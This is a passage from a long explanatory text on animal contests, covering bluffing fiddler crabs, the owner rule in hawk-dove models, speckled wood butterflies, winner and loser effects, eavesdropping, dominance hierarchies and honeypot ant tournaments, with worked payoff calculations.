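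The biologist Eldridge Adams, who had studied these animals in Panama, and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons later modelled the confrontation mathematically. According to the University of Rochester, they proved that bluffing can exist in a stable system of communication. In their model, only the strongest and weakest residents threaten. Threatening exposes a resident to injury if the intruder attacks. The strongest can bear that risk. The weakest have almost no chance of keeping the cavity by fighting, so they gain the most from a successful threat. Residents of intermediate strength win some fights without threatening, so they gain less from taking the risk.

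### Fiddler crabs with weak claws

Male fiddler crabs wave their one large claw at females and fight with it. If a male loses this claw, he grows another of similar length, but in some species the new one is permanently lighter and weaker. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (*Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, 2000) believed the regrown claw was the first known example of a dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight rivals.

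Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits in the fiddler crab Uca mjoebergi*, had crabs in northern Australia pinch a force sensor, and found that regrown claws closed significantly less strongly than original ones, even after allowing for size. They also measured the force needed to pull a crab out of an artificial burrow. Among males with original claws, those with larger claws for their body size tended to grip harder and resist pulling more. Claw size did not predict grip strength or resistance to pulling among males with regrown claws, after accounting for body size.

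About 7.4% of the males in this population had regrown claws, and other males could not tell them apart. To see how well the bluff worked, Lailvaux and colleagues released males away from their burrows and recorded each one's first fight with a male that owned a burrow:

| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights the resident won |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| original | regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
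| regrown | original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Among fiddler crabs, intruders with regrown claws did at least as well as other intruders, but residents with regrown claws lost more often than other residents. Lailvaux and colleagues explain that an intruder can choose whom to challenge, while a resident has to face every challenger or lose his burrow. Bluffing therefore works best for males that can avoid rivals who might test them.

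Muramatsu and Koga, in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, found far more bluffers in a related species on a Japanese mudflat. Of the 139 males they recorded in fights, 29 (21%) had regrown claws. These males tended to fight smaller opponents. They also fought more often against males whose large claw was on the opposite side, which probably makes it harder for the two to grip tightly. They won 15 of 36 fights (42%) against males with original claws. Muramatsu and Koga estimated that males with regrown claws would have won only 29% of these fights if their opponents' claws had been the same length, and would have needed a claw 2.1 millimetres longer for an even chance.

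The bluff often failed when a fight became serious. Of 73 fights between males with original claws, 17 reached the last stage, in which one male tries to fling the other. Only 2 of 36 fights reached that stage when one male had a regrown claw, though this difference could be due to chance. In one fight, a male with a 17.2-millimetre original claw defeated a male with a 24.6-millimetre regrown claw. The larger male fled just before their claws locked. But the study by Callander and colleagues showed that a weak claw doesn't always make a crab give up early.

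Of the 21 males with original claws who beat bluffers, nine had a shorter claw than their opponent. Muramatsu and Koga call this persistence a counter-bluff, meaning the males act as if any large claw might be weak. But the males need not suspect a bluff. If they quit when they reach their own limits, as many armed species seem to, they will sometimes outlast a bluffer without paying much attention to his claw.

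### Why do rivals still take notice?

A male that ignored large claws would challenge every bluffer, but he would also have to fight every male whose claw was as strong as it looked. If he beat all the bluffers and lost to all the honest males, his chance of winning would equal the share of bluffers among the males with large claws. By the threshold formula from earlier, if a burrow is worth 4 and a defeat sets him back 10, fighting them is worthwhile only if more than 71% of the large claws are fakes. If 21% are fakes, he would lose an average of about 7 per challenge, so he does better to assume a large claw is strong and leave.

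A signal can stay useful with a steady minority of bluffers, as long as they don't become too common. As their numbers grow, more rivals find it worthwhile to test a display, so bluffers get hurt or lose their burrows more often and bluffing brings less benefit. If bluffers became so common that animals did better by ignoring the signal than by heeding it, selection would favour those that ignored it.

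Injury and moulting also limit the number of bluffers among fiddler crabs and mantis shrimps. A male fiddler crab has to lose his claw before he can grow a weak one, and a mantis shrimp is soft only for a while after each moult. Bluffing may benefit these animals greatly, but that alone can't make bluffers more common. A gene that gave healthy crabs long, weak claws from the start would not be limited in this way.

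The share of bluffers that a rival should tolerate also depends on the value of the prize. If the burrow were worth 40 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 20%, so testing every large claw would be just worthwhile in a population where 21% were weak. Males with more to gain should therefore be harder to bluff. Muramatsu and Koga's crabs fit this to some extent. When both males had burrows, 62% of fights ended at the first, safest stage, compared with 40% when one was an intruder without a burrow. But this difference may also arise because neighbours who know each other have less reason to test each other's claws.

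## Why does the owner usually win?

In species from sea urchins to mammals, the animal that reached a place first tends to win disputes over it (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006, *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*). Owners may win simply because they are stronger, but ownership could also be one of the irrelevant differences that Maynard Smith and Parker described as settling disputes.

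To see how, add another strategy to the hawk-dove game, again with V = 4 and C = 10. An animal with this strategy plays hawk if it is the owner and dove if it is the intruder. Biologists call the strategy "bourgeois", and "the owner rule" is a plainer name for it. Suppose that every animal is the owner in half of its meetings, and that owners and intruders are equally strong and want the prize equally. The average payoffs are:

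| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a follower of the owner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a follower of the owner rule | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

A hawk among followers gets 4 as an owner, because the intruder leaves, but −3 as an intruder, because the owner fights back, so it averages 0.5. A dove averages 2 as an owner and gets nothing as an intruder, so it averages 1. Followers never fight each other and average 2, the same as assessors, and they need to know only who arrived first. As in the basic game, though, hawks take over if the prize outweighs the harm from an injury.

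In an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, ownership was nearly the only difference between the contestants. As Maynard Smith and Parker describe it, Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while another male could watch. When the watcher joined them, he avoided conflict and let the first male keep her. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the first to arrive kept her. Each male gave way once, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain the result. But the male who arrived first may have valued the female slightly more, because he had already put effort into winning her over.

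### Why don't intruders win instead?

The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, in which owners give way and intruders attack. Followers of this rule average 2 against each other, while a hawk averages 0.5 against them and a dove 1, as before. A lone follower of the owner rule does even worse among them, averaging −0.5, because it has to fight whenever it is the owner. Each rule can therefore keep the other out, and the payoffs don't explain why one should be common and the other rare.

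Yet Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat. One is a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, though they cite a later paper as a reason for caution about this example. The other is the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity.

Biologists usually explain the rarity of the opposite rule, in which the intruder wins, by infinite regress. An animal that took a territory would lose it to the next visitor, then evict another owner, and so on, which would leave little time for breeding. But this lost time doesn't necessarily give any single owner a reason to stay, since it would have to fight an intruder that is ready to fight back.

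In *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014) tested the argument with a hawk-dove model in which two animals may meet repeatedly, and an animal loses something by either taking or giving up ownership. When the animals were likely enough to meet again, the owner rule could become the only stable convention. In other cases, the opposite rule survived. When fighting did little harm, repeated meetings could even make the opposite rule stable where only the hawk strategy would otherwise have been stable.

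A small difference in how much each animal values the territory may explain more. Suppose a territory is worth 5 to its owner, who has already built a nest there, and 3 to an intruder. In a population of 40% hawks and 60% doves, all of which ignore ownership, every animal averages 1.2 per contest. A newcomer that follows the owner rule averages 1.45, while one that follows the opposite rule averages 0.95, so only the owner rule can spread in this population. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same for the war of attrition. The opposite rule would still be stable if it became common.

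### A butterfly in a patch of sunlight

For a long time, the best-known evidence for a pure convention came from the speckled wood butterfly. Nick Davies, one of the biologists behind the toad experiment, studied it near Oxford in the summer of 1976. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the study in *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females, while others patrolled the treetops. If another male entered an occupied sunspot, the two flew up in a spiral for a few seconds, then the owner came back and the intruder left. When Davies removed owners, newcomers settled in the sunspots and defended them, so intruders evidently wanted the territories.

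Davies then kept an owner in a net until a newcomer had settled, and released the old owner. The newcomer won every time, even if he had been there for only a minute or two and the old owner for hours. Davies had expected the old owner to drive the newcomer off. As a check, he released other owners into empty sunspots, which they quickly reoccupied. This shows they could still fly and wanted the territory, but it doesn't show that they were as fit to fight as before.

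In another test, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing, and managed it only five times. When the two males discovered each other, they fought, and Davies remembers the fight as extraordinarily escalated. Presumably each male took himself for the owner, so the owner rule would lead both to fight. Davies did not record who won.

Maynard Smith and Parker had already described a similar experiment by the biologist Gilbert. He let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks, he released both on the hilltop, and they had a long and damaging fight.

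In 1998, Stutt and Willmer proposed a different explanation of Davies's result, which was that the hotter male wins. A male warms up in a sunspot and may cool down in a net, so removing the owner could have made him likely to lose. Davies told Sridhar that he had not considered this because the newcomers came from treetops that were also in the sun. He added that later studies cast doubt on the temperature explanation.

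Davies had also marked his butterflies with coloured spots without checking whether the colours affected their contests. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* later found that small artificial marks could influence who won in this species. According to *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, males with a red spot were more likely to win than males with a green one. But it is hard to see how the spots could have made every newcomer win.

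More seriously, later work did not confirm the result. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which an owner left for a while, another male moved in, and the old owner typically retook the sunspot after an aerial contest. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed contests that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, compared with the few seconds Davies saw. In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their experiments suggested that more aggressive males accumulate as residents.

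Motivation also affects who wins. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it and were more likely to win. abugblog (2011) reports that experience in a sunspot helped even males that had initially been subordinate. Such a male had probably not become much stronger, but he had more reason to hold the place.

Sunspots can be valuable. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put a resident and a non-resident male in an enclosure with a single sunspot and let virgin females choose between them. Residents got about twice as many matings, mainly because males usually discovered females flying through the sunspot. But in Davies's wood, most treetop males eventually got a sunspot. Davies now thinks intruders gave up so quickly because a place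 that would soon be vacant was not worth a big fight.

Butterflies are also an awkward test of the hawk-dove game because they have no functional weapons. Parker and Rubenstein point out that neither rule is stable unless an actual fight would do enough damage. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* argues that males chase each other because they can't tell what they are chasing. If so, a male that leaves may be neither respecting the owner nor judging the owner's strength.

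### Getting to know a territory

Davies originally wanted to do his experiment with pied wagtails, but they were too hard to catch. He expected a newcomer to become harder to evict as it learned its way around, since a familiar territory is worth more. Krebs later tested this with great tits in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removing resident pairs and releasing them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents.

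Growing attachment to the territory explains this gradual change, while a simple rule based on ownership does not. Davies suggested that speckled woods have less to learn, because a sunspot moves across the woodland floor during the day. Even a long-standing owner would know little more about his territory than a newcomer.

### Animals with nothing to lose

Grafen's argument about animals that always lose is a particular problem for the owner rule. An intruder that respects ownership will probably never breed if animals can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time, and vacancies are rare.

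Suppose a territory yields 4 offspring, and an intruder that waits has a 5% chance of ever finding a vacant one. Waiting is then worth 0.2 offspring. An intruder that dies fighting loses only 0.2 offspring, while one that wins gains 3.8, so by the threshold formula it should fight if its chance of winning is above 5%. If it had a 75% chance of finding a vacancy, waiting would be worth 3 offspring, and it should fight only if its chance of winning were above 75%.

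The more intruders respect ownership, the longer owners keep their territories, which makes a territory more valuable and gives an excluded animal less to lose by fighting. Patches of sunlight are an exception, because they disappear within hours while new ones form, and males can probably also mate elsewhere. Grafen therefore accepted that speckled wood butterflies might follow the rule that the owner wins, but he expected serious fights over long-term territories.

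He also suggested why owners may seem to win by convention when they don't. An intruder looking for a vacancy has to provoke any owner into showing itself, and leaves if one appears. It may also test several owners before fighting the weakest. An observer would record many quick retreats and only one real fight.

### How the population sets the value of ownership

In the hawk-dove game, the value of the prize and the harm from injury stay the same no matter how the animals behave. Kokko and colleagues let both depend on births and deaths in the population. In their model, owners breed while animals without territories, called floaters, search for one. A floater can take a vacant territory or challenge an owner, and the loser of a fight may die.

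When floaters fight, some of them die, so the survivors find vacancies sooner. In one of the paper's examples, half of all losers die. If every floater in that example respects ownership, the equations give one floater per territory, and a floater waits on average as long as an owner takes to produce two offspring. If every animal fights, there is only one floater for every eleven territories, and the wait is one-sixteenth as long. A floater may then do better to wait than to fight, which limits how many challenge owners. This doesn't limit how many owners fight back, because a territory is safer, and more worth defending, when there are fewer floaters.

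Kokko and colleagues modelled 1,000 populations in which every animal fought at first, choosing death rates, the danger of fighting and the rate of intrusion at random for each. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 populations, while 398 went on fighting and only 10 evolved the opposite rule. In those 10, the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters, a difference that is hard to imagine in nature.

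These figures don't estimate how common each outcome is in real species, because real death rates are not random draws. The opposite rule was also stable whenever the owner rule was, so the model explains why the opposite rule is rare only if evolution began with animals that ignored ownership.

Under partial respect, owners always defend and only some intruders challenge them. This would explain why intruders approach owners at all, since approaching makes little sense if intruders always retreat.

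Kokko and colleagues then made half of the animals strong from birth and let the strong always beat the weak. In one example, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters, because strong animals won territories and kept them. The share of intruders that challenged an owner fell from about 40% to about 23%. Most intruders had already been retreating before the animals differed in strength.

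Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) describe another feedback in *Punish the thief*. When some owners defend more readily than others and intruders can tell which ones do, caution in intruders and aggression in owners can reinforce each other. This can maintain ownership even if defence does little to prevent theft directly.

### How much is pure convention?

Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept a pure convention as the explanation, and that he doesn't think anyone still considers arbitrary differences important. Leimar and McNamara also think owners usually win because they are stronger or value the territory more. Kokko and colleagues disagree in part, arguing that owners may well be stronger but still owe much of their success to a convention that strength merely reinforces.

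Data on who wins fights can overstate or understate respect for ownership. Strong owners will win most fights even if no intruder respects ownership, while the intruders that respect it most retreat without fighting and so aren't counted. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of cichlid fish that left out such retreats, which made up 95% of encounters. To measure respect for ownership, researchers need to record how often intruders challenge owners, as well as who wins.

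No case described here clearly shows a convention deciding the winner without strength or value also playing a part, though Kummer's baboons come close. A convention is most plausible where an animal that gives way can soon find something as good. A convention also requires rivals to agree on who the owner is. Krebs's great tits had longer and more physical contests when a former resident pair met its replacements than when residents met neighbours or ordinary intruders. Both pairs had held the territory, so each had some claim to be the owner.

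## How do past contests settle later ones?

Two animals that have fought before can use the result to settle a new dispute, much as strangers use ownership. If both remember who won, the loser can leave at once without either testing the other again. A past result can also affect contests between animals that have never met. A loser may become timid towards strangers, a bystander may learn which rivals to avoid, and an animal that saw A beat B and B beat C might work out that A would beat C. When the same animals in a group regularly give way to the same others, biologists call the pattern a *dominance hierarchy*, or pecking order.

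### Remembering a rival

Karavanich and Atema (1998), in *Individual recognition and memory in lobster dominance*, let lobsters fight in pairs and tested the losers again. The losers backed away from the lobster that had beaten them, but fought an unfamiliar lobster that had beaten another opponent. The losers had evidently learned something about one particular rival, because a lobster that had merely lost confidence would have avoided both.

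Remembering past contests saves more fighting when the same two animals meet often. If a pair meets fifty times and the first fight settles the matter, memory can spare them the other forty-nine. A group of four contains only six pairs, but a flock of 100 hens contains 4,950, and each hen would have to fight and remember 99 others. Many of those pairs might seldom meet again. Memories also fade. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) reports that cichlid fish forget each other as individuals after two weeks apart.

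### Winner and loser effects

Winning a contest can make an animal more likely to win later ones (the *winner effect*), and losing can make it less likely to win them (the *loser effect*). Both effects can appear against an opponent the animal has never met. They are easy to confuse with differences in strength, since a strong animal tends to win its second fight whether or not the first one affected it. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding the first result themselves, for example by giving the animal a much larger or much smaller opponent, and then testing it against an equal.

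*Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* gives the usual explanation, that a win or loss changes an animal's estimate of its own fighting ability and of what it is likely to lose by fighting. Suppose an animal starts by expecting to win half its fights, and gives this expectation the same weight as one past win and one past loss. A real loss makes its record one win in three, which lowers its estimated chance of winning to 33%, while a real win raises it to 67%. If the prize is worth as much to the animal as avoiding an injury, then under the threshold formula it should fight when its chance is above 50%, so a single result decides whether it challenges the next stranger or leaves.

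Rutte and colleagues pooled published experiments in *What sets the odds of winning and losing?* (2006) and estimated that a win roughly doubles an animal's chances in its next contest, while a loss cuts them to about a fifth. Chase and Lindquist report that in one species of cichlid, earlier losers lost 87% of their next contests when the fish met in isolated pairs, but a previous win had no effect. In a 1997 study of copperhead snakes, Gordon Schuett likewise found that winning gave males no later advantage, but males that had lost kept losing, even to opponents 10% smaller.

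Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006) concluded in their review, *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, that loser effects tend to last longer than winner effects. In Hugh Drummond's 1998 experiment with blue-footed boobies, chicks used to dominating a nestmate were six times as aggressive as inexperienced chicks, and chicks used to submitting were much less aggressive. Over ten days the winner effect weakened, while the loser effect stayed the same.

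One likely reason is that only winners keep testing themselves. The animal that put its chance at 67% after a win will fight again, and if it loses, its estimate falls back to 50%. The one that put its chance at 33% after a loss avoids the next fight, so it learns nothing and may go on underrating itself for a long time. An animal may also lose little by giving up if it can breed without a high rank. In the simulations in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, animals from established groups recovered from their injuries and then met an inexperienced stranger of equal ability. Low-ranking animals showed stronger loser effects than top-ranking ones showed winner effects, and the loser effects were strongest when most reproduction did not depend on contests.

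An old result can also change how an animal responds to a more recent one. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser* describes 480 staged contests between killifish. Fish that had lost the day before were less likely to display or attack first than fish that had won, and less likely to win contests that ended without escalation. The previous day's result had a larger effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on those that had won a month earlier.

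In some species, past contests have little effect on later ones. In *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle*, relative size predicted the winner of a male's first contest, but the result had no detectable influence on his second. Beetles that can judge an opponent's size directly may gain little from relying on past results.

### Watching others fight

An animal can watch a rival fight and learn about it without risking injury. Oliveira and colleagues (1998), in *Know thine enemy*, let male Siamese fighting fish watch one fight between neighbours and hid a second from them. Afterwards the males took longer to approach and display to the winner of the fight they had watched than to its loser. They treated the winner and loser of the hidden fight alike. The hidden fight tested whether the males could recognize a loser without having seen it lose, since a beaten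 fish might look or behave differently.

In *Eavesdropping on visual cues in green swordtail fights* (2002), Earley and Dugatkin placed a fish behind a clear partition, a one-way mirror or an opaque wall while two rivals fought on the other side, then let it meet one of the fighters. Fish that had seen the fight were less likely to attack the winner, escalate against it or beat it, and whether the fighters could see them made no difference. They were also wary of losers that had persisted or escalated before giving up. The bystanders had apparently noticed both who won and how well each fish fought.

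Biologists call this eavesdropping. It remains unclear how widespread eavesdropping is, even among birds, whose territorial calls biologists have studied intensively. *A nocturnal rail with a simple territorial call eavesdrops on interactions* notes that researchers have thoroughly tested only a relatively small number of bird species.

### Why an audience can lead to more fighting

In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (2001), the biologist Rufus Johnstone added eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game and found that fights became more common. An eavesdropper in his model plays dove against a rival that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. Many researchers had expected eavesdropping to reduce violence, since observers can keep away from dangerous rivals, according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*.

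Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the stable mixture. With the usual values of V = 4 and C = 10, they lead to these results:

| | Without eavesdropping | With eavesdropping |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40% | 40% |
| Doves | 60% | 14% |
| Eavesdroppers | none | 46% |
| Meetings that become fights | 16% | 33% |
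| Average payoff | 1.2 | 0.37 |

Fights become twice as common because winning one contest now also helps a hawk in the next. If a hawk has just won, the next eavesdropper it meets backs down and leaves it the whole prize of 4, whereas after a loss it has to fight that eavesdropper, for an average of −3. The difference is 7, and 46% of rivals are eavesdroppers, so winning today adds about 0.46 × 7 = 3.2 to what a hawk can expect from its next contest, on top of the 4 it wins today. Doves lose most of their contests, and after each loss they are attacked if their next rival is an eavesdropper.

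Eavesdroppers do avoid some fights. Counting both hawks and eavesdroppers, animals choose to attack 63% of the time. If they attacked at random, 40% of meetings would become fights, but only 33% do. This reduction is too small to offset the extra aggression.

Because the animals in the hawk-dove game are equally strong, an eavesdropper can learn from a rival's last result how the rival tends to behave, but not who would win a fight. In a later model in which strength varies, eavesdropping makes fights less frequent, because weak animals gain more by avoiding a proven winner than by building a reputation. Baker and colleagues found that as eavesdroppers become worse at telling who won, the amount of fighting returns to what it would be without eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is therefore most likely to encourage fighting when rivals are similar in strength and eavesdroppers follow the results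 closely.

### Working out a result nobody has seen

Five rivals can be paired in ten ways, and a bystander may see only a few of those fights. In *Fish can infer social rank by observation alone*, Grosenick, Clement and Fernald (2007) tested whether male cichlids could infer who would win the fights they had not seen. Eight bystanders watched staged fights in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. The experimenters chose rivals of similar size and arranged who would win, so the bystanders could not just pick the bigger fish.

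Later each bystander could swim towards either of two rivals. Between A and E, the fish preferred to stay near E. Counting wins could explain this preference, because A had won every fight they saw and E had lost every one. The choice between B and D was the important test, because the bystanders had never seen these two fight and each had won once and lost once, so counting wins would not separate them. The bystanders still preferred D, which ranks below B if B beats C and C beats D.

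A simpler kind of learning might produce the same preference. B had appeared alongside A, which always won, while D had appeared alongside E, which always lost, so the bystanders could have associated B with success without working through the chain. The experiment also measured where they chose to swim, not whether they would fight. Even so, the fish behaved sensibly towards a pair they had never seen fight each other, and an animal that can do this needs to watch far fewer fights.

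### Does rank record strength?

In many species, small groups form a linear hierarchy, in which A dominates all the others, B dominates all except A, and so on down to an animal that dominates none. If a coin toss decided which animal dominated in each pair, only about one in 6,700 groups of eight would form a linear hierarchy. The pattern does not necessarily mean that the animals have sorted themselves by strength.

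Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002), in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*, let groups of four cichlids form a hierarchy, separated the fish for two weeks so that they forgot each other, and then put the same four back together. If rank reflected lasting differences in strength, most groups should have formed the same order again, but only 27% did. In the rest, two, three or all four fish changed rank.

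The fish probably had not changed in two weeks, judging by a comparison that Chase and Lindquist describe. When two fish met alone, were separated for two weeks and met again, the same one dominated in 94% of pairs, compared with 75% of pairs that were part of a group of four. If all six pairs in a group had repeated their results as reliably as isolated pairs, and independently of each other, about 69% of the groups would have kept their order.

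Strength still had some effect. Four fish can form 24 orders, so only about 4% of groups would have repeated theirs by chance. But a fish's rank in these groups was a poor guide to how it would do against a given rival alone. Loser effects don't explain the difference either, at least in the simple form that works for pairs. Earlier losers lost 87% of contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance.

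Something about the group must have influenced who dominated whom. Chase and Lindquist propose that hierarchies become linear because animals quickly break up loops, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. When they simulated groups in which every pair interacted and loops were quickly broken up, the orders were mostly linear, with brief interruptions like those in real groups of hens. A linear order can therefore arise even if the animals' positions in it are partly accidental.

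Other species may sort themselves into ranks more reliably. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that groups quickly formed hierarchies according to size. By contrast, Alcazar, Hilliard and colleagues (2014) found in *Brains over brawn* that experience could overcome a size disadvantage in another cichlid. Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise (2022), in *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies*, list individual traits, conventions and group dynamics as possible influences on how a hierarchy first forms. A rank that arises largely by accident can still prevent fights if the animals agree on it.

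### When does one animal defer to another?

Two animals that remember their past contests could settle into dominance, but they could also share the prize each time or fight each time. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) examines when each outcome is stable. In its model, the same two animals repeatedly play the hawk-dove game for a prize worth 1, which they split equally if both play dove. A fight subtracts 0.1 from the winner's payoff and more from the loser's.

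Suppose losing costs 0.2 and both animals know who is stronger. Sharing gives each of them 0.5 and giving way yields 0, so they can compare those amounts with what a fight would bring:

| Stronger animal's chance of winning | Its average from a fight | Weaker animal's average from a fight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.41 | 0.30 | they share |
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.13 | they keep fighting |
| 90% | 0.79 | −0.09 | the weaker gives way |

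At 55%, the weaker animal does better by fighting than by giving way, so it can credibly threaten to fight if the stronger one takes everything. The stronger animal shares because it would get less from a fight. At 70%, the weaker animal is still willing to fight, but the threat no longer works because the stronger one prefers fighting to sharing. At 90%, the weaker animal does better by leaving than by fighting. The stronger animal starts to prefer fighting to sharing at about 64%, and the weaker one stops being willing to fight at about 82%.

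If the penalty for losing is 0.6, the constant fighting disappears. The animals share when the stronger one's chance of winning is below 60%, and the weaker one gives way otherwise. If the penalty is 1.2, even two nearly equal animals do badly by fighting, so dominance is the only outcome and a tiny difference decides who gives way. Hall and colleagues concluded that sharing is stable only when fighting does little harm and rivals are similar in strength, which may explain why dominance hierarchies are so common.

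In one model, animals start without knowing who is stronger and learn only from their fights. The most successful learners fight for a while, then settle into a relationship that avoids further fights. They take longer to settle when they are evenly matched, as animals do when assessing each other's strength within a single contest.

Learners that gave up too easily did worse. Suppose the penalty for losing is 1.2 and each animal attacks as long as it estimates its chance of winning at 50% or more. If both animals start as if they had already won one fight and lost one, the first fight decides which becomes subordinate, and an animal that would win 70% of fights has a 30% chance of ending up in that position. If both start as if they had won four more fights than that, one has to fall five fights behind before it gives way. The stronger animal then has only about a 1% chance of becoming subordinate,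 but settling the matter takes about twelve fights. The most persistent learners also did less well when the penalty for losing was this high.

### When the result goes out of date

Hall and colleagues assumed that strength never changes. Real animals grow, age, tire and recover, so an accurate result can go out of date, as can a settlement between states when one of them grows stronger. In their model an animal updates its beliefs only after a fight, so one that always gives way stops updating them. A male that lost at two years old could therefore still defer at four, when he would win. The dominant animal may not notice the change either, because the other's retreat looks the same as before.

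A subordinate can check whether an earlier result still holds by challenging again. For a single prize with V = 4 and C = 10, a challenge is worthwhile only if the subordinate's chance of winning is above 71%. But if the loser would also give way in the next nineteen contests, winning is worth 80, and the threshold falls to 11%. Overturning a result is therefore more valuable when animals respect results more reliably. The dominant animal stands to lose as much as the subordinate would gain, so it has a strong reason to fight back.

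Hens that have settled their ranks sometimes challenge each other again. According to *The centennial of the pecking order*, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who described pecking orders in chickens, wrote in 1922 that an order can change when one hen rebels against the hen above her. In one group of four that Chase and Lindquist describe, the hens traded attacks for about twenty minutes and then stopped counterattacking. The counterattacks resumed about an hour later, then ceased again. About half of 14 such groups had a non-linear order at least once in twelve hours. Strauss and Shizuka (2022) note in *The dynamics of dominance* that researchers know ranks change but usually treat hierarchies as fixed for practical reasons.

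Displays could make some of these challenges unnecessary. A fallow buck that can hear when a rival is worn out does not have to rely on the result of a fight early in the rut.

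## Have groups settled disputes by limited combat?

The banded mongoose groups described earlier seemed to respond to their own numbers but not to their rivals'. Colonies of the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus* may be able to judge both. Hölldobler's *Tournaments and slavery in a desert ant* describes how opposing colonies summon their workers to a disputed site, where hundreds of ants perform display fights.

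Most ants that dispute territory fight, and many workers die. Lumsden and Hölldobler (1983), in *Ritualized Combat and Intercolony Communication in Ants*, point out that workers are usually sterile, so a colony that loses some of them loses labour but can still reproduce. Honeypot ants have a particular reason to avoid such losses. They feed on termites that turn up in unpredictable places, so their colonies have no fixed borders. Hölldobler (1981) found that a colony defends only the ground where it is currently foraging. Neighbouring colonies therefore clash often, and deadly clashes would constantly drain their workforce.

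In a tournament, two workers meet head-on, then turn side by side, standing on stiff legs with their abdomens raised. They drum on each other with their antennae and kick. After a few seconds one ant, usually the smaller, gives way, and both go on to new opponents. Some ants inflate their abdomens or climb onto pebbles, which makes them seem larger. Meanwhile, scouts run home and return with 100 or more nestmates, and the other colony usually responds by doing the same.

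### How could an ant tell which colony is larger?

Lumsden and Hölldobler suggested that each worker might keep a rough count of the nestmates and rivals she meets. Let p be the share of ants at the site that belong to one colony. To estimate p to within a margin b, and be right 95% of the time, a worker needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p)/b²

encounters. This gives:

| Share of ants from one colony | Encounters needed for a margin of 10 percentage points | For a margin of 1 point |
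|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | about 9,600 |
| 90% | 35 | about 3,500 |

A tournament usually involves hundreds of ants, so a worker could hardly reach the finer margin, but the rougher one is enough to recognize a rival force nine times as large. Lumsden and Hölldobler thought this fitted their observations, since lopsided tournaments end quickly while even ones can last for days. But they also suggested a rate of about one encounter a second, at which 96 encounters take less than two minutes, so rough counting doesn't explain why even tournaments last so long. They may go on because neither colony has enough ants to push the other back.

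Workers might also judge a rival colony by the size of its ants. Young colonies produce only small workers, and start producing large ones once they are big enough to support them. A worker that keeps meeting large opponents is therefore probably facing a mature colony.

Alternatively, the ants may not estimate anything. When one colony outnumbers the other, some of its workers can't find a free opponent. An outnumbered ant that keeps running into these idle rivals might go home for help, which would bring reinforcements when its colony needed them. In 1983 Lumsden and Hölldobler had no data to distinguish these explanations, but they proposed following individual ants, because an ant that counts has to roam over much of the site, while one that reacts to idle rivals can stay in one corner.

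### When a colony turns out to be weak

If a colony can't match its rival's numbers, the tournament moves towards that colony's nest. A force at least ten times as large as the other often goes on to raid the nest. The raiders kill the queen or drive her away and carry off the young. They eat some of these captives, but many become workers in the raiders' colony.

Learning who would probably win a fight helps a weak stag, which can walk away unhurt. It helps a weak ant colony much less, because its nest, queen and young stay where they are. The stronger colony also learns that an attack is safe, and nothing outside the two colonies restrains the winner. A weak colony therefore has good reason to look strong.

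Numbers are also likely to predict how a real battle between colonies would end. Pfeiffer and Linsenmair compared ritual fights in a rainforest ant from Borneo with those of desert ants and applied Lanchester's theory of battles to their findings. In this theory, a small advantage in numbers matters more when fighters can gang up on an opponent, because the strength of a force then grows with the square of its numbers. If 300 fighters destroy 200 of equal quality, about √(300² − 200²) = 224 of the larger force survive when they can gang up, and about 100 survive when they can fight only one against one.

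### Dances and small fights in New Guinea

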